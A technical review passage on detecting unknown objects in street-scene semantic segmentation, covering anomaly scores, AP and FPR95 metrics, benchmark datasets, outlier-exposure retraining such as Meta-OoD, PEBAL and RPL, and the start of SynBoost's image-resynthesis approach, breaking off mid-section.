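# Detecting unknown objects in semantic segmentation with synthetic outliers and anomaly scores: SynBoost, PEBAL, RPL and the quality of their object masks

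## Unknown objects in street scenes: the task, the scores and the pixel metrics

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a neural network assigns a class label, such as "road", "car" or "sky", to every pixel of an image. The network can only use labels that its developers chose before training. If a pallet has fallen off a lorry and no label fits it, the network still gives it one, which may well be "road". Anomaly segmentation aims to find the pixels of such unknown objects. The usual method is to compute an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be higher where the pixel belongs to an unknown object.

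Much of the recent work trains this score on stand-ins for unknown objects. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) does so with SynBoost, which compares a photograph with a second image generated from the labels the network predicted. PEBAL, from *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021), learns an extra class for pixels that fit no known one. RPL (residual pattern learning, 2023) attaches a trained module to a segmentation network and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. These methods build on simpler scores that need no extra training. Nearly all the evidence comes from street scenes and from networks trained on one dataset, Cityscapes.

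### Nineteen labels for everything

Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, published 5,000 finely annotated street images from 27 cities in and around Germany, 2,975 of them for training. They avoided heavy rain and snow. The annotators labeled 30 classes, of which the benchmark uses 19 and excludes the rest as too rare. Eight of the 19 are for people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven are road, sidewalk, terrain, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, vegetation and sky.

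Training a network on this list relies on the closed-set assumption that every pixel in every future image belongs to one of the 19 classes. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, point out that no dataset of complex outdoor scenes can guarantee this. Di Biase and colleagues give examples of what happens when the assumption fails. The network segments a bird properly but labels it a person, and it labels a dog as a patchwork of person, vegetation and terrain. Some boxes on the street disappear because they get the same label as the road around them. The patchwork suggests some uncertainty, but the output for the bird and the boxes looks as decisive as it would for a real person or road.

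An inlier pixel belongs to a class that the network was trained to label, and an outlier pixel belongs to an object that fits none of those classes. The distinction depends on how the classes are defined, not on how the object looks. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that a car in a novel colour is still a car and therefore not an anomaly.

Cityscapes also has a void label, which annotators used for whatever they could not assign to a class. The label covers animals, luggage, chairs and movable bins, along with mountains and the backs of traffic signs. Both training and evaluation ignore void pixels. Some objects that count as unknown have therefore appeared in the training images, but training did not penalise the network for any label it gave them. In this field, an "unknown" object is one without a class label, even if it appeared in the training images. For this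 reason, Chan and colleagues do not regard void regions as strict anomalies. In their test images, void marks the pixels that the evaluation skips.

### Four scores from the same logits

For each pixel the last layer of a segmentation network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Write z(c) for the logit of class c. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

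p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where the sum runs over all known classes k.

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. Four standard anomaly scores use nothing but these numbers, and in each a higher value means a more suspicious pixel:

- maximum softmax probability: 1 − max p(c)
- entropy: −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)
- maximum logit: −max z(c)
- free energy: −log Σ exp(z(c)), with the natural logarithm

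Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. With 19 classes, it ranges from 0 to about 4.25 bits. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the free energy. Both scores were first proposed for whole images. The general formula for the free energy is −T log Σ exp(z(c)/T), where T is a temperature. At T = 1, it is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator (*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025).

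That denominator separates the four scores into two pairs. Adding 5 to every logit of a pixel leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the first score and the entropy stay the same, while the maximum logit score and the free energy each drop by 5. Only the last two scores depend on the overall level of the logits. Three invented pixels with three classes show the effect of this difference.

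| Logits | Softmax probabilities | 1 − max p | Entropy (bits) | −max logit | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | −10 | −10.0 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.49 | 1.47 | −2 | −2.7 |
| (10, 9.8, 1) | 0.55, 0.45, 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.99 | −10 | −10.6 |

A pixel with logits (10, 2, 1), say a patch of road in the middle of the lane, is easy to classify. With (2, 1.5, 1), no class has a large logit. With (10, 9.8, 1), two classes have large and nearly equal logits, as might happen where road meets sidewalk. Entropy is high for both of the last two pixels, but free energy is high only where no class has a large logit. Entropy therefore flags borders between known classes, which free energy need not do.

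Street scenes contain many object boundaries, and Di Biase and colleagues observe that softmax uncertainty is often high along these boundaries instead of on the anomalies. Tian and colleagues object more generally that samples near a decision boundary may just be hard inliers, and that anomalies need not lie near one. Lis and colleagues tested other uncertainty measures, based on the spread of repeated predictions or of predictions from separately trained networks, and found that the uncertain regions tended not to coincide with the unknown objects.

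Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit to address a related problem. When a classifier has many similar classes, it splits the probability among them, so an ordinary image can get a low maximum probability only because its exact class is hard to determine. The maximum logit was clearly better than the softmax score on average on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and nearly tied with it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes.

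Liu and colleagues argue from the training loss that unknown objects should have small logits. For one example with true class y, the loss is −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(k)). Minimizing this loss raises the true logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to its current probability. Since the true logit comes to dominate the sum, training lowers the free energy of familiar inputs, but it has no comparable effect on unfamiliar ones. They also show why softmax loses this difference. The logarithm of the maximum probability equals the free energy plus the largest logit, and for familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the free energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

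The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The training loss does not change when a constant is added to all the logits of an example, so it does not fix their overall level, which is a by-product of training. A border pixel can also have small logits. With logits (3, 2.8, 1), its free energy is about −3.7, close to that of the pixel that fits nothing. And if the pixel with logits (10, 2, 1) belongs to the bird that the network labelled a person, it looks normal on all four scores. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) opens with a similar example, a tiger that a strong segmentation network labels as a person with high confidence.

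Maximum logit and free energy should differ little. With 19 classes, the sum of exponentials is between 1 and 19 times its largest term, so the two scores differ by at most log 19, about 2.9.

### Thresholds and calibration

To turn a score map into a mask, one picks a threshold and flags every pixel whose score exceeds it. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold using only inlier data, so that a high fraction of familiar inputs goes unflagged. If that fraction is 95%, the false-alarm rate on familiar scenes is 5% by construction. SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark of Chan and colleagues, by default uses the threshold that works best against the true labels. This is fine for comparing methods, but a car on the road can't choose its threshold this way because it doesn't have the true labels.

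Calibration here means that one fixed threshold gives a similar false-alarm rate in new scenes. For anomaly scores, this matters more than the usual sense of the word, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a threshold of −6 on the free energy works well on city asphalt, where most road pixels score around −8. On a gravel track, every energy might rise by 3. The road pixels would then score around −5, above the threshold, and the whole road would be flagged, even if a box lying on it still scored higher than the gravel.

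In practice, anomaly scores change with the surroundings. Blum and colleagues saw many false positives in scenes that look different from Cityscapes, and the segmentation network also assigned wrong labels in the same places. Chan and colleagues split their obstacle images by road surface and found no method that performed consistently across all of them. They report that cracks and leaves can cause false alarms, and that gravel or a wet road may differ enough from the training images to be mistaken for an anomaly.

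### What AP and FPR95 measure

Two pixel metrics dominate this literature, and neither requires anyone to commit to a threshold in advance. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly outliers. Recall is the share of outlier pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision, or AP, is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, and some papers call it AuPRC. FPR95 is the share of inlier pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of outlier pixels. (Liu and colleagues count inliers as the positive class in their FPR95, so their figures do not compare with those from street scenes.)

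AP and FPR95 depend only on how the scores rank the pixels, so adding 3 to every score in a test set changes neither. A good AP is therefore not evidence that the scores are calibrated. Evaluated on its own, the gravel track from the example above could yield an excellent AP even if the mask at the old threshold is useless. Drift between images within a test set worsens both metrics, because they pool all the pixels, but drift from one test set to the next does not affect them.

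A method's AP should be compared with that of a random score, which equals the share of outlier pixels because a random score has the same expected precision at every threshold. This baseline was 0.3% on the real images used by Blum and colleagues and 2.5% on one of their synthetic sets. Maximum softmax probability reached 1.8% on the real images, which is better than chance but still close to worthless. Blum and colleagues prefer AP to the more familiar ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, because outliers are so rare that false positives can far outnumber true positives even when the false positive rate is low.

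A low FPR95 can mislead in the same way. Take an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, the Cityscapes format, and an object that covers 0.12% of it, about 2,500 pixels. At an FPR95 of 5%, the detector wrongly flags about 105,000 inlier pixels, 42 times the object's area, and only about 2% of all flagged pixels belong to the object. If the evaluation counts only the road, and the road fills 39% of the image, the false area is still around 41,000 pixels, or 16 times the object's area. For half of the flagged pixels in the full image to be correct at 95% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

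Both metrics count pixels, so one large cow can affect the score more than dozens of small boxes. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions.

### The test sets

LostAndFound is the oldest of the common test sets. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) placed 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, on the ground in 13 street settings and filmed them from a car. They annotated 2,104 frames of 2048 by 1024 pixels. The labels cover only the obstacles and the free space in front of the car. Some of the obstacles are children and bicycles, which a network trained on Cityscapes is trained to recognize, so Chan and colleagues filter those images out.

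Fishyscapes, from Blum and colleagues, reuses part of this material. For its Lost & Found part, they removed the sequences with children and bicycles and labelled the background, so that buildings and trees count too. This part has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images. Fishyscapes Static takes Cityscapes validation images and blends in objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes from Pascal VOC, a general photo dataset. The objects appear at random sizes and positions, sometimes with artificial fog added to the scene. Static has 30 public and 1,000 hidden images. Fishyscapes Web pastes in objects crawled from the internet, and all of its images are withheld, according to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

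Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the use of blended objects because their lighting and orientation rarely match the scene, so a detector may pick up the editing rather than the strangeness of the object. Results from Blum and colleagues partly support this. Between March and June 2019 they updated the objects in Fishyscapes Web and made the blending more realistic. The AP of their own best detector there, which estimates how typical a network's internal features are, fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The other detectors that use internal features also lost AP, while those based on softmax, Bayesian sampling or training with void pixels held steady or improved, so traces of editing do not help every method equally.

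RoadAnomaly, from Lis and colleagues, contains 60 internet photographs, scaled to 1280 by 720 pixels, of animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment on or near the road. The objects and surroundings vary far more than in LostAndFound.

SegmentMeIfYouCan extends that collection and has two tracks. RoadAnomaly21 contains 100 web images with 26 types of anomaly, which may appear anywhere in the picture and cover 0.5% to 40% of it. RoadObstacle21 contains 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 types of object on the road. The task in this second track is to find any obstacle, known or not, though Chan and colleagues chose objects that also count as anomalies, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. The evaluation covers only the road. The labels of both tracks are hidden.

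The sets differ greatly in how much of the image the outliers fill. The table gives the shares that Chan and colleagues report, the AP that a random score would get at those shares, and their results for maximum softmax probability, all with the same network. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Outlier pixels | Inlier pixels scored | AP, random | AP, max softmax | FPR95, max softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
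| LostAndFound test, known classes removed | 0.12 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 0.23 | 81.1 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 40.5 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.8 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 28.0 | 72.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12 | 39.1 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 16.6 |

An AP score means little without the name of its test set. An AP of 28 on RoadAnomaly21 is only twice what chance would give, while 30 on LostAndFound is nearly 40 times chance. The first two rows come from the same original recordings, but their AP differs by a factor of five. Much of that gap probably comes from what counts as background. On LostAndFound the detector has to tell a box from the road, while on Fishyscapes it has to tell the box from the whole street. Lis and colleagues, who scored their methods on LostAndFound both ways, also found the road-only version easier.

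Tian and colleagues ran all four basic scores on the same segmentation network, which allows a fair comparison. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Score | LostAndFound test | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | Fishyscapes Static, validation | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 38.2 / 18.6 | 4.6 / 40.6 | 19.1 / 24.0 | 15.7 / 71.4 |
| Entropy | 50.7 / 17.0 | 10.4 / 40.3 | 26.8 / 23.3 | 17.0 / 71.1 |
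| Maximum logit | 65.5 / 15.6 | 14.6 / 42.2 | 38.6 / 18.3 | 19.0 / 70.5 |
| Free energy | 66.4 / 15.7 | 16.1 / 41.8 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 19.5 / 70.2 |

Scores that keep the level of the logits have higher AP on every set, and maximum logit and free energy come out nearly equal, as their formulas suggest they should. FPR95 barely changes on the real Fishyscapes images, where free energy is slightly worse than plain softmax. On RoadAnomaly, all four scores flag about 70% of the inlier pixels at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. With a second, smaller network, Tian and colleagues found the same order in AP, except that maximum logit and free energy tied on RoadAnomaly, but free energy had the worst FPR95 of the four on Fishyscapes Static. A better formula on the same logits ranks the easier outlier pixels higher but does little for the hardest ones, whose logits look like those of a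 known class.

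## 2018 to 2021: Training the network on objects borrowed from other datasets

No formula can separate pixels that have the same logits, so the network itself has to respond differently to unfamiliar objects. From 2018 on, several groups tried to teach it this by adding images from other datasets to the training data as stand-ins for unknown objects.

### Outlier exposure for whole images

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave this approach its name and tested it on image classifiers. They took a trained classifier and continued its training on two kinds of images: labelled images of its own classes, and images from a second, much broader dataset. The quantity to minimise was

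(loss on labelled images) + λ × (loss on stand-in outliers).

The second loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a uniform distribution, so it is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight λ sets how much the stand-ins count. For images, λ was 0.5, a value chosen on separate validation outliers so that classification accuracy barely changed.

Nobody knows in advance which unknown objects will turn up, so the stand-ins used in training will differ from them. The stand-ins help only if the network learns general cues for unfamiliarity, and the results suggest that it often does. When a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 was trained with stand-ins from a large collection of small web images, its false-alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several kinds of outliers kept out of the training. A house-number classifier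 trained with natural photographs as stand-ins became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs.

But the cues a network learns from substitute outliers do not always help it detect new ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as the substitutes, the classifier quickly memorised how the noise looked and detected new outliers no better than before.

### From images to pixels

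A photograph of a street with a cow in it is mostly ordinary street, so classifying the whole image as normal or anomalous is of little use. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) trained a detector for individual pixels, a few months before the outlier exposure paper. It was a separate network whose only task was to distinguish road scenes from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. They labelled every pixel of the road scenes an inlier and every ImageNet pixel an outlier.

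Many of those outlier labels are wrong, since ImageNet photographs also show cars, roads and trees. Bevandić and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on road scenes as often as on ImageNet images. They estimated that cars appear in about one ImageNet image in a hundred but in almost every road scene, so the network is trained on car pixels labelled as inliers far more often than on car pixels labelled as outliers.

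Bevandić and colleagues tested the detector on WildDash, a set of difficult driving images that also includes some indoor scenes and pure noise. With road scenes from Vistas, a large and varied driving dataset, in its training data, the detector reached an AP of 89.2%, compared with 10.1% for maximum softmax probability from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. When Cityscapes supplied the only road scenes, the detector's AP was 32.1%, and it flagged every WildDash image, including ordinary streets. They attribute this to all Cityscapes images coming from the same camera. A network can separate Cityscapes from ImageNet by recognising the camera, without learning anything about objects.

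The detector also had trouble with single objects. In the paper's examples, it missed every animal pasted into a street scene. It had trained only on images that were entirely inlier or entirely outlier, so it had learned to judge the type of picture.

Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) moved the detector into the segmentation network in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*. Their network has two output layers, called heads, that share the same features. One head predicts the known classes and is trained only on inliers. The other, the outlier head, estimates each pixel's probability of being an outlier and overrides the class label when that probability passes a threshold. They also pasted small pieces of ImageNet images into the street scenes, so that the same training image contained both inlier and outlier pixels.

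They compared this design with three others that used the same features and stand-ins. One trains the class head to give a uniform output on outliers, as in outlier exposure. Another treats outliers as one extra class. The last uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class and flags pixels that score low on all of them. The table gives AP for telling whole WildDash images from images of unrelated scenes, AP for detecting animals pasted into WildDash images, and the mean IoU of the segmentation, all in percent. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of pixels assigned to a class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number assigned to it in either. Mean IoU is the average over the classes.

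| Design | AP, whole images | AP, pasted animals | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers in training, maximum softmax | 55.7 | 6.0 | 49.1 |
| Outlier head | 99.3 | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| Uniform output on outliers | 99.5 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| Extra class | 98.9 | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| Yes-or-no output per class | 98.8 | 57.3 | 42.7 |

Any network trained with outliers easily detects whole outlier images, but the designs differ in how well they detect pasted animals. Bevandić and colleagues found that the uniform-output network produced many false positives at the borders between known classes, a common problem with softmax scores. The outlier head avoids some of these.

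Every design that trained on outliers also lost segmentation accuracy. The design with an outlier head lost the least, 1.7 points. Its class head was never trained directly on the outliers, but the two heads share features, so training one changes the features the other receives.

### Entropy maximisation on COCO images

The best-known method of this period needs no extra head. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, retrained finished segmentation networks to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects, and then added a second stage that checks each flagged region. Later papers usually call the method Meta-OoD. (Robin Chan was also the first author of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark.)

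The stand-ins come from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Chan and colleagues removed all images that show Cityscapes classes such as people or cars, along with small images, which left 46,751. The training loss has two terms:

L = (1 − λ) × average of [−log p(y)] over Cityscapes pixels + λ × average of [−(1/19) Σ log p(c)] over COCO pixels

Here y is the true class of a pixel, and the sum runs over the 19 known classes. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which keeps the network good at its original task. The second is the outlier exposure loss applied to pixels. It reaches its minimum of log 19, about 2.94, only when all 19 probabilities are equal, which is also when the softmax entropy is highest.

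The slope of the second term with respect to the logit of class c is p(c) − 1/19, so training lowers the logits of classes with more than an equal share of the probability and raises the rest. For the pixel with three classes and logits (10, 2, 1) from the previous section, where the equal share is 1/3, training lowers the first logit and raises each of the other two about half as fast. If training continued until all three were equal, each would be 4.3, and the free energy would have risen from −10.0 to −5.4. Entropy training can therefore also improve scores that use the level of the logits.

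In each epoch, or pass through the training data, Chan and colleagues mixed 297 random COCO images into the 2,975 Cityscapes images. For their main network, a large DeepLabv3+ model trained by Nvidia, they set λ to 0.9 and retrained for four epochs. If every image in the mix counts equally, this weight makes the two terms nearly even, since 0.1 × 2,975 is about 298 and 0.9 × 297 is about 267. For DualGCN, a weaker network, they found that 0.25 worked best, over 11 epochs. They give no rule for choosing λ, so anyone with a different network has to search for it again.

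Retraining greatly changed the pixel metrics when entropy was the anomaly score. The figures are percentages, with AP first and FPR95 second. Those for Fishyscapes Static cover the 30 public images.

| Network | Test set | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | LostAndFound test | 46 / 35 | 76 / 9 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Fishyscapes Static | 28 / 18 | 81 / 5 |
| DualGCN | LostAndFound test | 36 / 30 | 51 / 12 |
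| DualGCN | Fishyscapes Static | 7 / 46 | 38 / 21 |

The DeepLabv3+ figures are somewhat inflated, because the 76% on LostAndFound is the peak over the training epochs, measured on the test images themselves. Over eight runs with different random COCO images, AP averaged 72.6% on LostAndFound and 73.5% on Fishyscapes Static, with standard deviations of about 4 and 6 points. The gain from retraining is still far larger than this variation. Retraining left the running time at 2.4 seconds per image, compared with over 33 for Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction many times with parts of the network randomly switched off.

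Results depended heavily on the choice of stand-ins. Chan and colleagues had first tried the void regions of Cityscapes, which need no second dataset. The network got better at flagging void objects in new Cityscapes images, but its AP on LostAndFound fell from 46% to 17% because entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels. Chan and colleagues conclude that void regions lack diversity.

A later result makes that explanation less certain. Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL with objects from about 1% of the COCO classes, in effect a single class, and AP on the real Fishyscapes validation images still averaged 53.6%. With three quarters of the classes it averaged 57.9%, and each figure varied by three or four points between runs, so a greater variety of classes helped only a little in this test. Wrong labels are another possible cause. Bevandić and colleagues avoided void regions because these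 contain many inliers, and a network trained to make uncertain predictions on such pixels will also do so on similar pixels elsewhere.

### A second classifier for whole regions

Raising entropy on unknown objects also raises it in some places that contain none. The second stage of Meta-OoD is meant to remove these false alarms one region at a time, an early attempt to judge regions instead of pixels.

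Chan and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and flag every pixel above a threshold. Each connected group of flagged pixels is a candidate region. For each candidate they compute 83 numbers from the softmax output, including the mean and variance of the entropy inside the region and along its edge, its size, its position in the image, the ratio of its area to its boundary, and the classes that the network predicts just outside it. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, then accepts or rejects the region. Because the model is linear, one can see which features matter. The most informative feature was the softmax probability for road before entropy training, and the region's mean entropy afterward.

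The test used LostAndFound. A false region touches no real object, and a missed object has no flagged pixel in an accepted region. F1 combines these two kinds of error with the number of hits, and a perfect score is 1. Each table cell shows the result without the region classifier, then with it.

| Threshold | Network | False regions | Missed objects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | original | 7,349 / 412 | 218 / 302 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
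| 0.3 | retrained | 8,068 / 290 | 191 / 308 | 0.26 / 0.82 |
| 0.5 | original | 809 / 94 | 662 / 686 | 0.58 / 0.71 |
| 0.5 | retrained | 1,215 / 145 | 415 / 447 | 0.60 / 0.80 |

At the threshold of 0.3, which Chan and colleagues recommend, most of the improvement comes from the region classifier. It removes 7,778 false regions from the retrained network's output, but also increases the number of missed objects by 117. The classifier brings F1 to 0.79 without retraining, and retraining adds only 0.03. Retraining matters more at 0.5, because the original network scores many objects below that threshold and the classifier can't recover them.

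The paper's main result is a 52% cut in errors, from 1,242 for the original network at its best threshold, 0.6, to 598 for the full method. The error counts support this, but the F1 of 0.69 that the paper gives for the original network at that threshold looks like a misprint. The other rows imply about 1,650 objects in total, so 158 false regions and 1,084 missed objects give an F1 of about 0.48. The original network's best F1 without the classifier would then be the 0.58 in the table, and the full method's advantage in F1 would be larger than the paper states.

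The test counts a region as correct if it shares at least one pixel with a real object, which makes the results look better than they would in use. Chan and colleagues chose this rule to overlook as few hazards as possible, but under it a speck on the corner of a pallet and a blob that covers half the lane both count as hits. An F1 of 0.82 therefore does not show how accurate the masks' shapes are.

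The region classifier also learned from LostAndFound. It classified each region after training on all the others, many of which came from the same streets and contained the same obstacles. The entropy training used no LostAndFound objects, but the region classifier needs labelled examples of real false alarms and correct detections. It is unclear how well it would work on a gravel road or with another camera.

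### The objection to whole COCO images

Tian and colleagues criticise the use of entire COCO images as outliers. Almost every pixel in these images is an outlier, which they say makes training on the outlier loss unstable. The images also lack the surroundings in which an unknown object would normally appear, which they argue can harm the segmentation of known classes. They instead paste COCO objects into Cityscapes scenes. They also object that outliers make up too much of the training data. In Meta-OoD, about 9% of the training images are outlier images, whereas the obstacles in LostAndFound fill about 0.12% of the picture.

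The experiments with the outlier head give this objection some support. When Bevandić and colleagues trained on full ImageNet images, AP on the animals was 2.9% without pasting and 46.0% with it. They reason that a network cannot locate a border between inliers and outliers if its training images never contain one.

Meta-OoD reached an AP of 81% on blended objects without pasting objects into its training images, so mixed images are not essential. It probably works without them because entropy maximisation adjusts class outputs that already respond to local detail, whereas a new outlier head can succeed in training by recognising the type of picture.

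The claim about segmentation has weaker evidence. In the same experiment by Bevandić and colleagues, wrong outlier labels harmed segmentation more than missing context did. Pasting raised mean IoU only from 43.1% to 43.7%. Restricting the outliers to the labelled boxes around ImageNet objects, which excludes most of the roads and trees in the background, raised it by a further 3.5 points.

### What retraining costs in segmentation accuracy

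The other objection applies to any method that changes the segmentation network. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), who introduced RPL in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, argue that retraining shifts the boundaries between known classes, so that pixels of rare classes such as fence or sidewalk are misclassified as common ones such as road. On the Cityscapes test set, they found that mean IoU fell by 0.95 points with Meta-OoD and 1.27 with PEBAL.

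Chan and colleagues had already argued that the loss is marginal and worth the gain in safety. They report a drop from 90% to 89% on the Cityscapes validation set, though the average drop over their eight runs was slightly larger, from 90.3% to 88.95%. Tian and colleagues also report a small loss for PEBAL, of 0.2 to 0.7 points.

For the large network, a small drop on the validation images is weak evidence of how it would perform on new streets. Tian and colleagues note that Nvidia held out a different group of cities when training it, so the standard validation images were probably among its training images. A version that Nvidia trained on the standard split, without two refinements, scores 81.8%. The test set does not have this overlap, and Meta-OoD still loses only about one point there, so the reply holds up on average for this network.

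The losses were larger elsewhere. DualGCN fell from 80% to 76%, even though its outlier term had a much lower weight. Liu and colleagues also report a drop from 65.0% to 63.0% for DenseHybrid, another retraining method, on the synthetic street scenes of StreetHazards. Mean IoU can also hide a large loss in a single class. With 19 classes, the mean would drop by 0.95 points if one class lost 18 points and the others stayed the same. Such a loss would matter for a class like sidewalk. The mean alone therefore can't show whether rare classes suffer, as Liu and colleagues say they do.

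Pasting the outliers does not prevent the loss of labelling accuracy either. PEBAL pasted its outliers and retrained only the last block of the network, yet it lost more accuracy than Meta-OoD on the test set. One could keep the original network for the labels and use the retrained copy only for the anomaly score, but then the car has to run two large networks.

RPL avoids the loss because its segmentation network stays frozen. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained RPL's added module with Meta-OoD's entropy loss function. The module reached an AP of 52.1% on the real Fishyscapes validation images, compared with 41.3% for the retrained network, but 60.8% on the ten validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, compared with 80.1%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the module was trained on pasted objects and the retrained network on whole COCO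 images. Ten images are also a very small sample. Still, the results give no reason to think freezing improves detection on every dataset.

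## 2019 to 2021: SynBoost compares the photo with an image generated from its labels

A detector can also leave the segmentation network unchanged and check its labels against the photograph. If the network has labelled a box on the street as road, an image generated from those labels will show bare asphalt where the photograph shows a box. In 2019, Lis and colleagues built a detector on this idea, which is known as image resynthesis. SynBoost, published in 2021, adds uncertainty measures and a new kind of training example.

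### Image resynthesis

The method runs three networks in a row. A segmentation network labels the photograph, a generator turns the label map back into a street image, and a discrepancy network compares the two images and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

Older reconstruction methods used autoencoders, which compress an image and then restore it, on the assumption that they would restore unfamiliar objects poorly. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of everything in the image, including unknown objects. Generating the image from a label map prevents this copying because the map can represent only the known classes.

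The label map also loses most of the normal appearance of a scene. The label "car" does not include a colour, so a red car may be blue in the generated image, and subtracting one image from the other would flag much of the normal scene. The discrepancy network therefore has to learn which differences indicate an unknown object. It extracts features from both images with VGG, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, adds features from the label map, and measures how well the features of the two images correlate at each position.

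Lis and colleagues train the discrepancy network without any unknown objects. They take the correct label map of a Cityscapes image and give some randomly chosen objects the label of another known class. If a car's label is changed to vegetation, for example, the generator draws foliage in the shape of a car, and the discrepancy network learns to mark the area where the labels were wrong.

The hard part is comparing the photo with the generated image. In *This is not what I imagined* (2019), Haldimann, Blum and colleagues trained a network to judge whether patches of the two images show the same content. They tested it on 100 street images containing boats or snow, where it had to find both unknown classes and ordinary labelling mistakes. The best version reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, compared with 0.73 for softmax entropy and 0.5 for guessing. Their generator produced low-resolution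 images, and its training never converged. Slight differences in brightness also set off the detector, even where the content matched. Three of the four researchers later worked on SynBoost.

*Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had more success with the same idea. It applied the idea to unknown objects and ordinary segmentation failures, in street scenes and medical scans, and reports a 20% gain in AP on the synthetic scenes of StreetHazards.

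### Three ways to mislabel an unknown object

Di Biase and colleagues start from three ways a segmentation network can fail on an unknown object, illustrated by the bird, the dog and the boxes described in the first section. They argue that neither entropy nor resynthesis works for all three.

| What the network does with the object | Example | Softmax entropy | Image resynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
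| Takes it whole for one known class | Bird labelled as person | Low, so it misses the object | Generated person differs from the bird |
| Splits it among several classes | Dog labelled as person, vegetation and terrain | High, so it finds the object | Garbled patch, hard to compare |
| Absorbs it into the background | Boxes labelled as road | Low, so it misses the object | Generated road differs from the boxes |

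Entropy misses an unknown object whenever the network labels it confidently, whether as "person" or "road". Resynthesis fails on the object split among several labels because the generator cannmake a sensible picture from that mix, which leaves the discrepancy network little to compare.

The discrepancy network probably has trouble telling a garbled patch from a dog, though the two look nothing alike, because of how it is trained. Label swapping always changes a whole object to a single class, so the training data contains no examples of patchwork labels. If so, better training examples should reduce the problem, and SynBoost's results suggest that they do.

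The table's division is also too simple, because resynthesis can miss an object that the segmentation network labels entirely as one known class, if the object looks enough like that class. In examples from Lis and colleagues, the discrepancy network missed an animal labelled as a person and a load of hay labelled as vegetation. They argue that the car would still detect something there, because the label map contains a person. This is reasonable for the animal but less so for hay on a road, which a planner might treat as a hedge. The method also wrongly flags known things that look unusual, such as an odd fence or a dark sky.

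### From photograph to anomaly score

SynBoost uses finished segmentation and generation networks, both trained on Cityscapes, and leaves them frozen. From the softmax probabilities of each pixel it computes two uncertainty measures. One is the entropy, written H below. The other is called the softmax distance:

D = 1 − (largest probability) + (second-largest probability)

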